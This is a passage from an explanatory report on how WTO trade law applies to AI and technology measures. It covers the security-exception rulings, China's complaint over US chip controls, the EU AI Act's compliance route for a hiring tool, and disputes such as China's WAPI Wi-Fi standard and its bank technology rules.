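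The first WTO panel to interpret the national security clause was *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, in 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that no panel could review a government's judgment about its own security, and the United States, which was not a party, largely agreed. The panel ruled that it could decide whether an emergency existed, because that was a question of fact, and that the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine clearly was an emergency. It left Russia mostly free to choose its own security interests and measures, but required good faith, including that the measures be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests. Russia met that standard and won.

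A year later, a panel accepted only part of Saudi Arabia's security defense. Saudi Arabia had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating sports coverage owned by a Qatari network and others. The panel agreed that the break in relations between the two countries was an emergency, and it excused Saudi measures that kept Qataris from enforcing their rights in Saudi courts. It did not excuse the refusal to prosecute, because it could not see how letting the piracy continue protected anyone from terrorism, the security interest Saudi Arabia had named.

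The United States then lost a series of cases in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought four of them, over tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The American government argued that a worldwide glut of the metals threatened domestic producers that its security depended on. The panels found no emergency in international relations. A panel in another case rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". It understood an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states, and found that American concern about human rights in Hong Kong had not brought relations to that point. So a government that calls economic competition a security threat is unlikely to win under this part of Article XXI.

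### China's complaint about the chip controls

China opened its case on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, as Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade*. It challenged the controls that BIS had introduced that October on advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. It mainly claims that the United States treats exports to China worse than exports to other countries and restricts them in breach of Article XI. It also objects to rules that require companies outside the United States to follow American controls when their products contain American parts or rely on American technology.

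China's strongest evidence of American protectionism is a US statute that sets out the policy of keeping American "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". China quotes it in its complaint and argues that an export control with this aim is meant to hold back a competitor. The United States replied that it had acted to protect national security, and that such matters are political and not open to review at the WTO.

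Jaffe considers the outcome a close call. The United States should easily show a plausible link between chip controls and security, since officials said from the start that they wanted to slow China's military modernisation. It would have more trouble showing an emergency, after losing on that point in 2022. Its better argument is the clause on supplying a military establishment, which no panel has yet interpreted. It could support that argument with press reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. A panel would still have to decide how to treat chips that mostly go to commercial data centres, because a clause that covered them all would also cover a great deal of ordinary trade, as Czechoslovakia objected in 1949.

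As of April 2026, according to Jaffe, the complaint had not moved beyond consultations to a panel. China has expanded it several times, most recently in January 2025. The two governments have put more effort into direct pressure. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms, and China agreed to relax controls on minerals. When Washington announced further chip curbs in November 2026, a Chinese official condemned "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

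China has reasons not to press the case. A broad ruling against security-based export controls would weaken China's defence of its own restrictions on minerals, and a ruling in its favour would probably have no legal effect.

### Why a ruling may bind no one

A WTO panel's ruling binds the losing government only after the WTO's members adopt it, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body. Adoption is normally automatic, because every member, including the winner, would have to agree to block it. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body rules. Since the Appellate Body has no members, a losing government can appeal and delay adoption indefinitely. The winner then cannot get permission to retaliate with trade sanctions.

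All WTO members have to agree on each appointment to the Appellate Body, and since 2017 the United States has blocked every one. It argues that the judges created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case. On 24 November 2026 a proposal from 132 members to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

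The United States appealed the steel rulings and kept the tariffs. It did the same more recently over clean energy tax credits. In January 2026 a panel upheld all of China's claims and told the United States to withdraw the credits by 1 October (Palmer and Tamborrino, *WTO sides with China in clean energy dispute against US*, 2026). The United States appealed within weeks (LexisNexis, *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal*, 2026).

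Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The EU and China both belong to it, but the United States does not. In July 2025 the EU and China also agreed to arbitrate any appeal in their dispute over duties on electric cars, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's page *Definitive Countervailing Duties on New Battery Electric Vehicles from China*. A Chinese case against an EU rule on AI could therefore end in a binding decision, while one against the American chip controls could do so only if the United States lost and chose not to appeal.

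Even a binding ruling would come late for an AI company. Kanth expected the chip case to take three to four years, and the usual WTO remedy is for the losing country to change its rule, without compensation for sales already lost. A developer that replaces its model every year could miss sales of three or four models before its government won the case.

WTO members are discussing reforms, including making panel rulings final. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (October 2026) says the talks have produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. Governments can also raise a trade concern without going to a panel. Between 1995 and May 2026, members raised 241 concerns in the WTO's main council on goods and reported 35 per cent of them as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

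### AI between goods and services

It is often unclear which of these tests an AI rule has to pass. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) lists as unsettled whether AI fits the TBT framework at all. One question is whether software counts as a good. Another is whether the rule counts as a technical regulation, which under the Appellate Body's definition must apply to an identifiable group of products, lay down their characteristics and be mandatory. A maximum error rate for X-ray software built into a scanner meets all three conditions. A duty to document training data or appoint a risk manager concerns the developer's conduct and may have no detectable effect on the product.

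The EU's seal ban fell outside the TBT Agreement's definition of a technical regulation because it depended on who had hunted the animal and why, not on the characteristics of the product. In 2024, when Malaysia challenged EU rules on palm-oil biofuel, a panel took a broader view and treated the conditions for counting a fuel as renewable as product characteristics. Lawyers can therefore argue either way about whether the EU AI Act, which attaches its duties to levels of risk, is a technical regulation. If a rule on goods falls outside the TBT Agreement, GATT still applies, and the defending government has to prove its case under Article XX.

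When a clinic sends its images to an AI service abroad, the foreign supplier's rights depend on what the clinic's government promised under GATS, often in the 1990s. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, because what general terms cover can change over time. On that reasoning, a promise to open the market for computer services could cover an AI service that did not exist when the government made the promise.

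In the other ruling, from 2005, the Appellate Body found that the United States had unintentionally promised to open its market to gambling services. Antigua and Barbuda had challenged American laws against internet gambling. The judges accepted that these laws were necessary to protect public morals, since remote betting made fraud, money laundering and gambling by children easier. But as in the menthol dispute, the problem was possible unequal treatment. The United States lost because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

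Governments could put off classifying downloaded software because they had temporarily agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That agreement has lapsed, and the WTO's General Council ended an October 2026 meeting without a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

### Four questions for any AI measure

The treaties differ in wording and in who carries the burden of proof, but the four questions on which the plug rule did well keep coming up in disputes. These questions are useful even where no panel could issue a binding ruling.

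*Does the government name a specific risk?* Australia named the harm from smoking and could point to research on packaging. Saudi Arabia named terrorism but could not connect it with pirated football broadcasts. A government that restricts an AI product should be able to name a specific harm, rather than a wish to stay ahead in technology, and explain how the restriction makes that harm less likely.

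A safety rule can break trade law if it treats domestic and foreign suppliers that pose the same risk differently. The United States lost on this point in disputes over menthol cigarettes and horse-race betting, and the EU lost in one over seal products. In each case the judges accepted the rule's aim but objected to an exemption. Exemptions are therefore the first thing to check in an AI rule, especially if they cover local products.

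A less trade-restrictive alternative counts against a rule only if it protects people as well as the rule does. Labelling met this standard in the dispute over Peruvian sardines, but a higher tobacco tax did not in the dispute over plain packaging. For AI, possible alternatives include accepting tests done abroad, examining a system without taking a copy of it, and requiring secure storage instead of refusing a sale.

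A supplier that has met every requirement should be able to sell. This was impossible when the EU's seal rules took effect, because no one could issue the required certificates. It was not guaranteed under China's raw-material licensing either, because officials could always ask for another document.

A government that relies on the security exception has to answer far fewer questions. Panels have asked whether its circumstances fit Article XXI and whether the measure could plausibly protect its security, but not whether a milder measure would be enough. A chip control could therefore be lawful even if the government had poor answers to the last three questions.

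## The EU AI Act as a condition of sale in Europe

The EU could hardly defend its AI Act with the security exception, because the Act does not cover systems for military, defence or national security use. It regulates AI that employers, hospitals, banks and public authorities buy. A complaint would therefore be decided under ordinary trade law, and the EU would have to answer all four questions.

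The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for those it classes as *high-risk*, requires that people be told they are dealing with AI in some other cases, and leaves the rest alone. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, the ones most like the plug rule.

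### A hiring tool's route to the market

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that ranks job candidates from their applications, and a German retailer wants to buy it. The Act covers any provider that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever its offices and servers are. It also covers a foreign provider whose customers use the system's output in the EU, so the company could not avoid the law by running the software in Canada and emailing the rankings to Germany. The Act treats downloaded software and remote services the same way, although WTO law may treat them differently.

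The company first has to work out which class its product belongs to. The Act lists eight areas in which AI can seriously affect people's lives, including education, policing and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a minor task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might be exempt, but software that builds a profile of each person cannot be, and ranking candidates usually involves profiling. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and still register the product. If the Canadian software also judged candidates' emotions from video interviews, the company could not sell that feature, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety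 reasons.

The high-risk requirements apply throughout the product's life. The company must look for ways its software could harm people, such as by marking down women who took time off to raise children, and reduce those risks. Its training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also document how the software works, build in automatic logs, and give the retailer instructions clear enough for its recruiters to interpret a ranking and overrule it. The software must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

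The Act does not define an appropriate level of accuracy or set a maximum error rate. Each company chooses its own measure of accuracy and reports the result in the instructions. This helps foreign firms, because they do not have to copy a European design. But a careful company could still find, after launch, that a regulator considers its error rate too high.

Next the company has to show that it complies, and for a hiring tool it carries out the conformity assessment itself. *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* (Ko, 2026) sets out the steps. The company checks its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements, then checks that it developed the software, and will monitor it, as the documents describe. If everything matches, it signs a declaration of conformity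 and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU law and can be digital for software. These checks are less strict than the ones Britain requires before a three-pin plug can be sold, and no outsider looks at the file unless a regulator asks for it.

Some products need an outside body to assess them, which EU law, like the British plug rules, calls a notified body. A provider of systems that identify people by their faces may assess itself only if it follows official European specifications in full. Most software for reading X-rays already goes to a notified body under EU law on medical devices, and the same body will check the AI requirements at the same time. According to Ko, a notified body that examines a system's documentation gets full access to the training and test data, can demand more tests or run its own, and later audits the provider. To limit duplicate work, the Omnibus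 requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, AI requirements that it can relax because other laws, such as the medical device law, already protect people equally well.

As a foreign provider, the Canadian company must also appoint in writing a representative in the EU. The representative confirms that the declaration and documentation exist, keeps copies for ten years and deals with regulators. It must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act. A German competitor does not need a representative, because German regulators can reach it directly. Finally, the company or its representative enters the product in a public EU database. The retailer and customers in the other 26 member states can then buy it.

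After the sale, the company has to monitor the software, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the product. If it breaks the rules, regulators can order the software off the market and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a banned practice the limits are €35 million and 7 per cent. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is lower. The Omnibus extended this treatment, except for banned practices, to firms with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. If the Canadian company had 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million, the change cut its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules from €15 million to €3 million.

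None of the high-risk duties applies yet. As of December 2026, the timetable runs as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
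| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as X-ray software |
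| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules for hiring tools, originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, by 16 months. A system that goes on sale before the new date is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but while it does it favours providers already in the market.

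### General-purpose models

A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks and be built into other products. Unlike high-risk systems, these models need no conformity assessment or CE marking before sale. The provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless they are in the most powerful group.

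The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

Only the Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the European market. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. A provider therefore answers the Commission's questions after its model is already on sale.

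The Omnibus also gave the AI Office control over many AI systems built on a model from the same developer. If OpenAI built a hiring tool on one of its own models, the AI Office would supervise it instead of a national regulator. The office could inspect the company's European premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Most of the companies affected would be American, and they would deal with a single, powerful regulator.

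### Standards that came late

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to define "appropriate" accuracy in terms an engineer can test. A *harmonised standard* is one that such an organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must prove that their systems meet each requirement.

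The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came only in October 2026. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in preparation.

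The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. In the preamble to the Omnibus, it concedes that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The delay at least avoided a repeat of the seal dispute, in which the EU's rules took effect before anyone could issue the certificates they required.

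Without standards, some companies also lose the right to assess their own products. A provider of face recognition software with no specification to follow must have a notified body assess it. A toymaker whose product relies on AI for safety must do the same, because toymakers may skip outside testing only if they apply harmonised standards.

This is harder on foreign firms because nearly all the notified bodies will be in Europe. Under Article 39 of the Act, a testing body outside the EU may do a notified body's work only if its country has an agreement with the EU and it meets the same conditions as a European body, or equivalent ones. Canada's trade agreement with the EU already lets each side's testing bodies certify toys, machinery and several other products for the other's market, but negotiators drew up that list long before the AI Act. Even a highly competent laboratory in Toronto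 could therefore be unable to certify AI for Europe until Canada and the EU agreed to allow it. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should pursue such agreements.

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own *common specifications* when the standards organisations refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, or produce a standard that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do this only if it expects no harmonised standard within a reasonable time, and it must withdraw the specifications once one appears. Providers that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a standard. Those that don't must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. After two missed deadlines, the Commission could make a good case for using this power on any topic where the standard is still far off.

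Foreign companies have limited influence over either kind of document. Since 2022, only national standards bodies have been able to cast the main votes on standards that the Commission requests under EU law, so a foreign company takes part mainly through a European subsidiary that sits on a national committee. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

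An international standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, already exists, and Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* discusses it alongside the European one. A Canadian company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 gets no presumption of conformity in the EU, because the Commission has not listed the standard. The EU has a reason to want a different one, since the ISO standard covers how an organisation manages its own use and development of AI, while the Act is concerned with whether a particular product harms people. Much of the paperwork probably overlaps, but a company that already has the ISO certificate would still have to pay for the rest.

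### Who pays, and who complains

American officials have threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, and some American analysts see the AI Act as part of the same problem. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the AI it regulates. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies.

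The market figures support this. American chatbots get more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. American developers produced 40 notable foundation models in 2024, and European developers produced three. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American companies also sell many high-risk systems in Europe, such as the Palantir software that police use in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Nagrath adds that Chinese developers escape most of the burden because they sell so little in Europe.

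However, a company with 95 per cent of a market would pay about 95 per cent of the cost of even a perfectly neutral rule. To show protection, Nagrath would need evidence that American firms pay more per sale than European ones do. But the fixed costs of compliance are lowest per sale for the companies with the most customers, which here are American. It is also unclear whom the Act would protect, since Europe has hardly any chatbot industry, although a government might hope that a costly rule would make room for one.

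Nagrath also objects that the Act calculates fines on a company's entire worldwide turnover, however little of it comes from AI. Nagrath compares Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year with about $13 billion a year from AI. A fine of 7 per cent would come to nearly $20 billion, more than all of that AI revenue, but that rate applies only to banned practices. The limit for breaking the high-risk rules would be about $8.5 billion. The method is hard on diversified companies, many of which are American, but it applies equally to European ones such as Siemens.

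Estimates of the ordinary cost of compliance are much smaller. The Commission estimates that certain high-risk systems would cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 each (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Song (2026), reporting for the Korean news site Wikitree, gives a figure of €29,300 per system per year. At the top of the Commission's range, a company with 500 customers would pay about €81 per customer, and one with 10,000 would pay about €4. The difference of €77 is far smaller than the €1,900 in the X-ray example, which assumed a test costing €1 million. A start-up with ten customers would still pay more than €4,000 per customer. These estimates may also be too low, because a company without a quality management system would have to build one, and nobody has yet taken a hiring tool through the finished rules.

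European firms have complained too. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Song describes the costs as a continuing burden on European firms that are trying to catch up with American ones. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

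The complaints from Europe's AI companies make it unlikely that they asked for the Act as protection from foreign rivals. They do not prove that the Act is free of protectionism, because companies may dislike a rule that harms their rivals even more. The later relief for small and mid-sized firms, which simplifies their documentation and lowers their fine limits, is easier to suspect of protectionism because Google and Microsoft are too large to qualify. But the Canadian company qualifies as easily as a German one of the same size, so the relief reaches some foreign exporters, unlike the American exemption for small egg farms. Regulators can also fairly argue that a fine of €15 million could destroy a small company.

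### The Act before the WTO

The EU notified its draft of the Act to the WTO in November 2021 and, according to Ko, treated it as a technical regulation. This gave other governments an early chance to object. At two meetings of the TBT Committee in 2022, China criticised a requirement that training and test data be "free of errors and complete". It argued that machine learning could not realistically meet this requirement and asked the EU to delete or define the phrase. The final Act requires such data only "to the best extent possible". European industry had also objected to the phrase, so China may have had little influence on the change.

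Notifying the Act to the WTO did not settle whether WTO rules on goods or on services govern a hiring tool that a retailer uses over the internet. In a 1997 dispute over magazines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that both sets of rules can apply to one measure. Ko, an official at South Korea's trade ministry who writes in a personal capacity, worries that a government could then notify only the goods part of an AI rule, so that its trading partners would not see the rule's full effect on trade.

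Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds that the Act's bans could conflict with both agreements. Under GATS, a ban can count as a quota of zero if the government has promised to let foreign suppliers sell that service. The EU's ban on software that infers workers' emotions could therefore break such a promise, even though it applies to European sellers too. The EU would then need an exception, most plausibly the one for public morals, which it invoked with partial success in the WTO dispute over its ban on seal products.

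Ko focuses on conformity assessment, where updates are a particular problem. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and included in the original assessment. Ko points out that a system that keeps learning may change in ways nobody planned. If regulators ignore those changes, the first assessment soon becomes a poor guide to the product. If they demand a new assessment for minor updates, the procedure may become stricter than trade law allows, and companies with frequent releases would suffer most.

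Ko also sees a possible conflict between the protection of trade secrets and the notified body's right to examine a trained model and its parameters. AI companies rely heavily on secrecy because patents protect algorithms poorly, and Ko doubts that the parameters would explain a model's decisions. The Act partly addresses this conflict by letting the notified body ask for the model only after it has tried every other reasonable way to verify compliance, and by requiring it to give reasons. The hiring tool does not go to a notified body, although a regulator investigating it could demand the source code under similar limits.

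The Commission could also cause a breach by rejecting a suitable international standard and imposing its own common specifications. Ko doubts that such standards will soon exist for risks like bias, because governments disagree about the values involved.

Ko concludes that the fault lies mainly with WTO rules, which negotiators wrote for physical products that stay the same after sale, and calls for a new approach to those rules. That seems fair for updates, but the EU deserves more of the blame on foreign certificates, where the existing duty to accept trustworthy foreign results gives a usable answer.

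### Answers to the four questions

The Act's bans and most of its high-risk categories name a use and a likely victim. A hiring tool, for example, can unfairly reject thousands of people, who may never learn why. The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are less precise because they rely on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do and does not identify any particular harm.

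European and foreign providers mostly face the same duties. The representative is an extra cost for foreign providers, but regulators need someone they can reach. It is harder to see a safety reason for giving small firms with an office or branch in the EU priority in *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies test products under official supervision before launch. The exemption for products already on sale would also be hard to defend in a trade dispute. The EU would struggle to explain why a hiring tool launched in November 2027 is safer than the same tool launched a month later, just as the United States struggled to justify its exemption for menthol cigarettes. The EU's best reply would be that the exemption is open to every provider, and that the established providers in much of the AI market are American.

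The Act is easy to defend against the objection that milder alternatives exist in the case of hiring tools, because it accepts a supplier's declaration that its product complies, which is Ko's example of a less restrictive procedure. Article 39 is harder to defend. If the EU refused a competent Canadian laboratory's results on face recognition only because no agreement existed, the refusal would not protect anyone from a faulty product.

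A provider that meets the requirements can sell throughout the EU. National governments generally cannot add their own AI tests, although they may give workers stronger protection against employers' use of AI. Under Article 82, regulators can require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Until the remaining standards appear, the Canadian company will have to decide for itself how accurate its rankings need to be, and will learn only after launch whether a regulator agrees.

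## Security reviews and bans on foreign technology

To sell under the AI Act, a company has to show that its product does certain things, such as keeping logs or letting a person overrule it. In a security review, a company usually has to show that its product does *not* do something, such as send data to a foreign government or shut down on a foreign command. That is much harder to show, because an engineer can search a system for a *back door*, a hidden way in, and find nothing but still have missed one.

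A review can also keep a product out before officials have found anything wrong with it. Suppose a bank is choosing between foreign and local servers of equal quality, and a regulator has just announced that the foreign ones may contain a back door. If the bank sees a 20 per cent chance of a ban, and replacing the servers would cost €1 million, choosing the foreign ones adds an expected cost of €200,000. The bank will buy local servers unless the foreign supplier cuts its price by more than that. The supplier then loses the sale without a ban, and its government has no formal decision to challenge.

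### China's alternative to Wi-Fi

In 2004 China came close to banning ordinary Wi-Fi equipment. The dispute began with a real security weakness: early Wi-Fi networks encrypted their traffic with a short key that all users shared, and attackers could break it easily. Gao (2008) recounts in *WAPI* how China's Ministry of Information Industry brought Chinese companies and research institutes together in 2001 to write a more secure replacement. They produced WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), which checks users' identities and encrypts what they send.

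On 26 November 2003 the government announced that from 1 December nobody could make, import or sell wireless network equipment in China unless it used WAPI. It treated the encryption algorithm as a national secret and gave it to only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. (Cromer puts the number at two dozen in *China's WAPI Policy*.) Foreign manufacturers could obtain WAPI only through production agreements with these companies, many of which were their competitors. Foreign chipmakers expected to have to manufacture in China, and expected their partners to learn their designs. The partners could also refuse an agreement or charge what they liked for one. According to a ministry official whom Gao cites, the Chinese side asked Intel for more than Intel would pay.

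Foreign companies protested, and the government postponed the deadline to June 2004. Many Chinese customers stopped buying. The head of Red-M, a British network security company, said its sales in China had slowed to "a trickle", according to IT World Canada's *Despite shelving WAPI, China stands firm on chip tax*. Intel and Broadcom, the largest maker of Wi-Fi chips, were ready to leave the market rather than comply. In March the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers to object.

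China and the United States settled the WAPI dispute in trade talks on 21 April 2004. China suspended the WAPI requirement indefinitely and agreed to work with international standards bodies. The United States promised to ease some of its controls on high-technology exports to China and to support China's bid for "market economy status" at the WTO. The agreement did not depend on whether Wi-Fi was secure enough, which nobody had decided. Red-M saw a surge in interest from Chinese customers.

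The suspension probably helped China too, because Chinese buyers would have had almost no wireless equipment to choose from if the ban had taken effect in June. By April only one Chinese computer maker, Founder, had certified WAPI products, and ministry officials told Gao that its access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make.

China then asked ISO to adopt WAPI as an international standard, which would have made the requirement easier to defend under the TBT Agreement. In the ballot that ended in March 2006, eight of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while its rival, an improved Wi-Fi security standard called 802.11i, won 24 of 31 votes. China had presented WAPI as the safer choice, but some members objected that they could not rule out a back door because China had kept the algorithm secret.

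China called the vote unfair, with some justification. Three of its five experts could not get US visas for an earlier meeting in Florida, and some ISO members remarked on heavy lobbying by the IEEE, the engineering association behind Wi-Fi. The lobbying may have increased the margin, but the objection to a secret algorithm was sound.

WAPI addressed a specific risk, but it failed in its treatment of suppliers, because a foreign company could comply only with a Chinese rival's help. Milder alternatives were available. The IEEE had offered to build WAPI into its own standard, and Cromer points out that the Chinese government could itself have licensed the algorithm to any manufacturer on equal terms. Cromer also argues that China should have used Wi-Fi because it was the international standard and the rest of the world thought it secure enough. That argument is weaker, since engineers were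 already replacing Wi-Fi's encryption because of its flaws. China later told government bodies to prefer Chinese wireless equipment, and signalled that foreign companies could license WAPI too.

### "Secure and controllable" banks

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave Chinese officials better reason to distrust foreign equipment when he disclosed that American spy agencies had planted code in technology exports. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission told Chinese banks, which relied heavily on American suppliers, that 75 per cent of their technology must be "secure and controllable" by 2019.

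Detailed guidelines followed in December. According to Schaub (2015), a lawyer at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, they required suppliers of certain products to file their source code with the regulator, register their intellectual property in China and set up a research centre there. Reading source code is a reasonable way to look for a back door, despite the risk of a leak, but the location of a research centre has little to do with whether a product contains one.

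The quotas were also odd as a security measure, and make more sense as a list of what Chinese manufacturers could already supply. All new servers, desktops and laptops had to qualify, as did half of new tablets and smartphones, according to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015). The law firm Pinsent Masons gives quotas of 50 per cent for new anti-virus software, 10 per cent for new software in general and 80 per cent for air conditioning in machine rooms. A back door is much easier to hide in software than in air conditioning, although cooling does matter, since a data centre that overheats has to shut down.

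Foreign suppliers could not easily find out what they had to do, because the regulator had not published the guidelines, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) noted. Banks still had to submit their plans by 15 March 2015. Schaub reports that the big foreign suppliers seemed to have received far fewer orders from Chinese banks during 2014, before the detailed guidelines existed. Snowden's disclosures alone may have frightened the banks, so the regulator may not have caused the whole fall.

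In March 2015 the United States put written questions to China at the WTO. It accepted that China could improve its banks' security, but it asked what "controllable" meant and whether "indigenous" software meant software written by Chinese nationals, software written in China or software with a Chinese copyright. It also asked whether China ruled out that a foreign product might be more secure than a Chinese one.

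China suspended the guidelines the next month. An official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that parts of them did not fit national principles and needed revision, according to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* by USITO, which represents American technology companies in Beijing. iTnews' *China suspends invasive cyber security rules* reported that the regulators planned to amend and reissue the guidelines but had not said when.

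### Complaints that never become lawsuits

The United States never sued over WAPI or the bank rules, and governments have continued to avoid suing over such measures. In *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, Lachmann (2025) found that members had raised 47 specific trade concerns about digital products in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade up to mid-2025, more than half of them since 2020. Several governments can raise the same concern, so the first column below adds up to more than 47.

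| WTO member | Digital concerns it raised | Digital concerns about its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| European Union | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU rules, including one about the AI Act. It has also complained about several countries' measures against Chinese telecoms suppliers such as Huawei. The US figure in the last column is small partly because the United States has few general rules for digital products. The main concerns about US measures came from China and involved restrictions on Chinese suppliers in the name of national security.

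Most of the complaints about China concern its cybersecurity rules. Between 2017 and November 2025, its Cybersecurity Law and its Encryption Law each came up 26 or 27 times. Members raised a related measure 37 times between 2011 and 2023. When the committee discussed three Chinese measures in June 2018, governments mostly referred to what they had said at the previous meeting. The committee has little time for any one complaint. Its agenda for June 2023 listed 68, according to the WTO.

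Members have marked 25 of the committee's concerns as fully or partly resolved, but none of the digital ones. This count may understate what the complaints achieve, since China abandoned one of its disputed cybersecurity measures and several governments have thanked Viet Nam for its constructive answers about its own measures. Lachmann thinks repeating a complaint is still useful because it keeps a government under pressure to justify its rule.

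None of the 47 has led to a lawsuit. One reason is that a losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Lachmann suggests another reason, that the complaining governments may want to keep similar measures available for themselves. Their positions on security do vary with who is regulating. When India argued that its security rules for telecoms equipment fell outside the TBT Agreement, the United States replied that the agreement covers security rules. Yet the United States has told WTO panels that they have no authority to review its own security measures.

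### Nvidia's H20 chip

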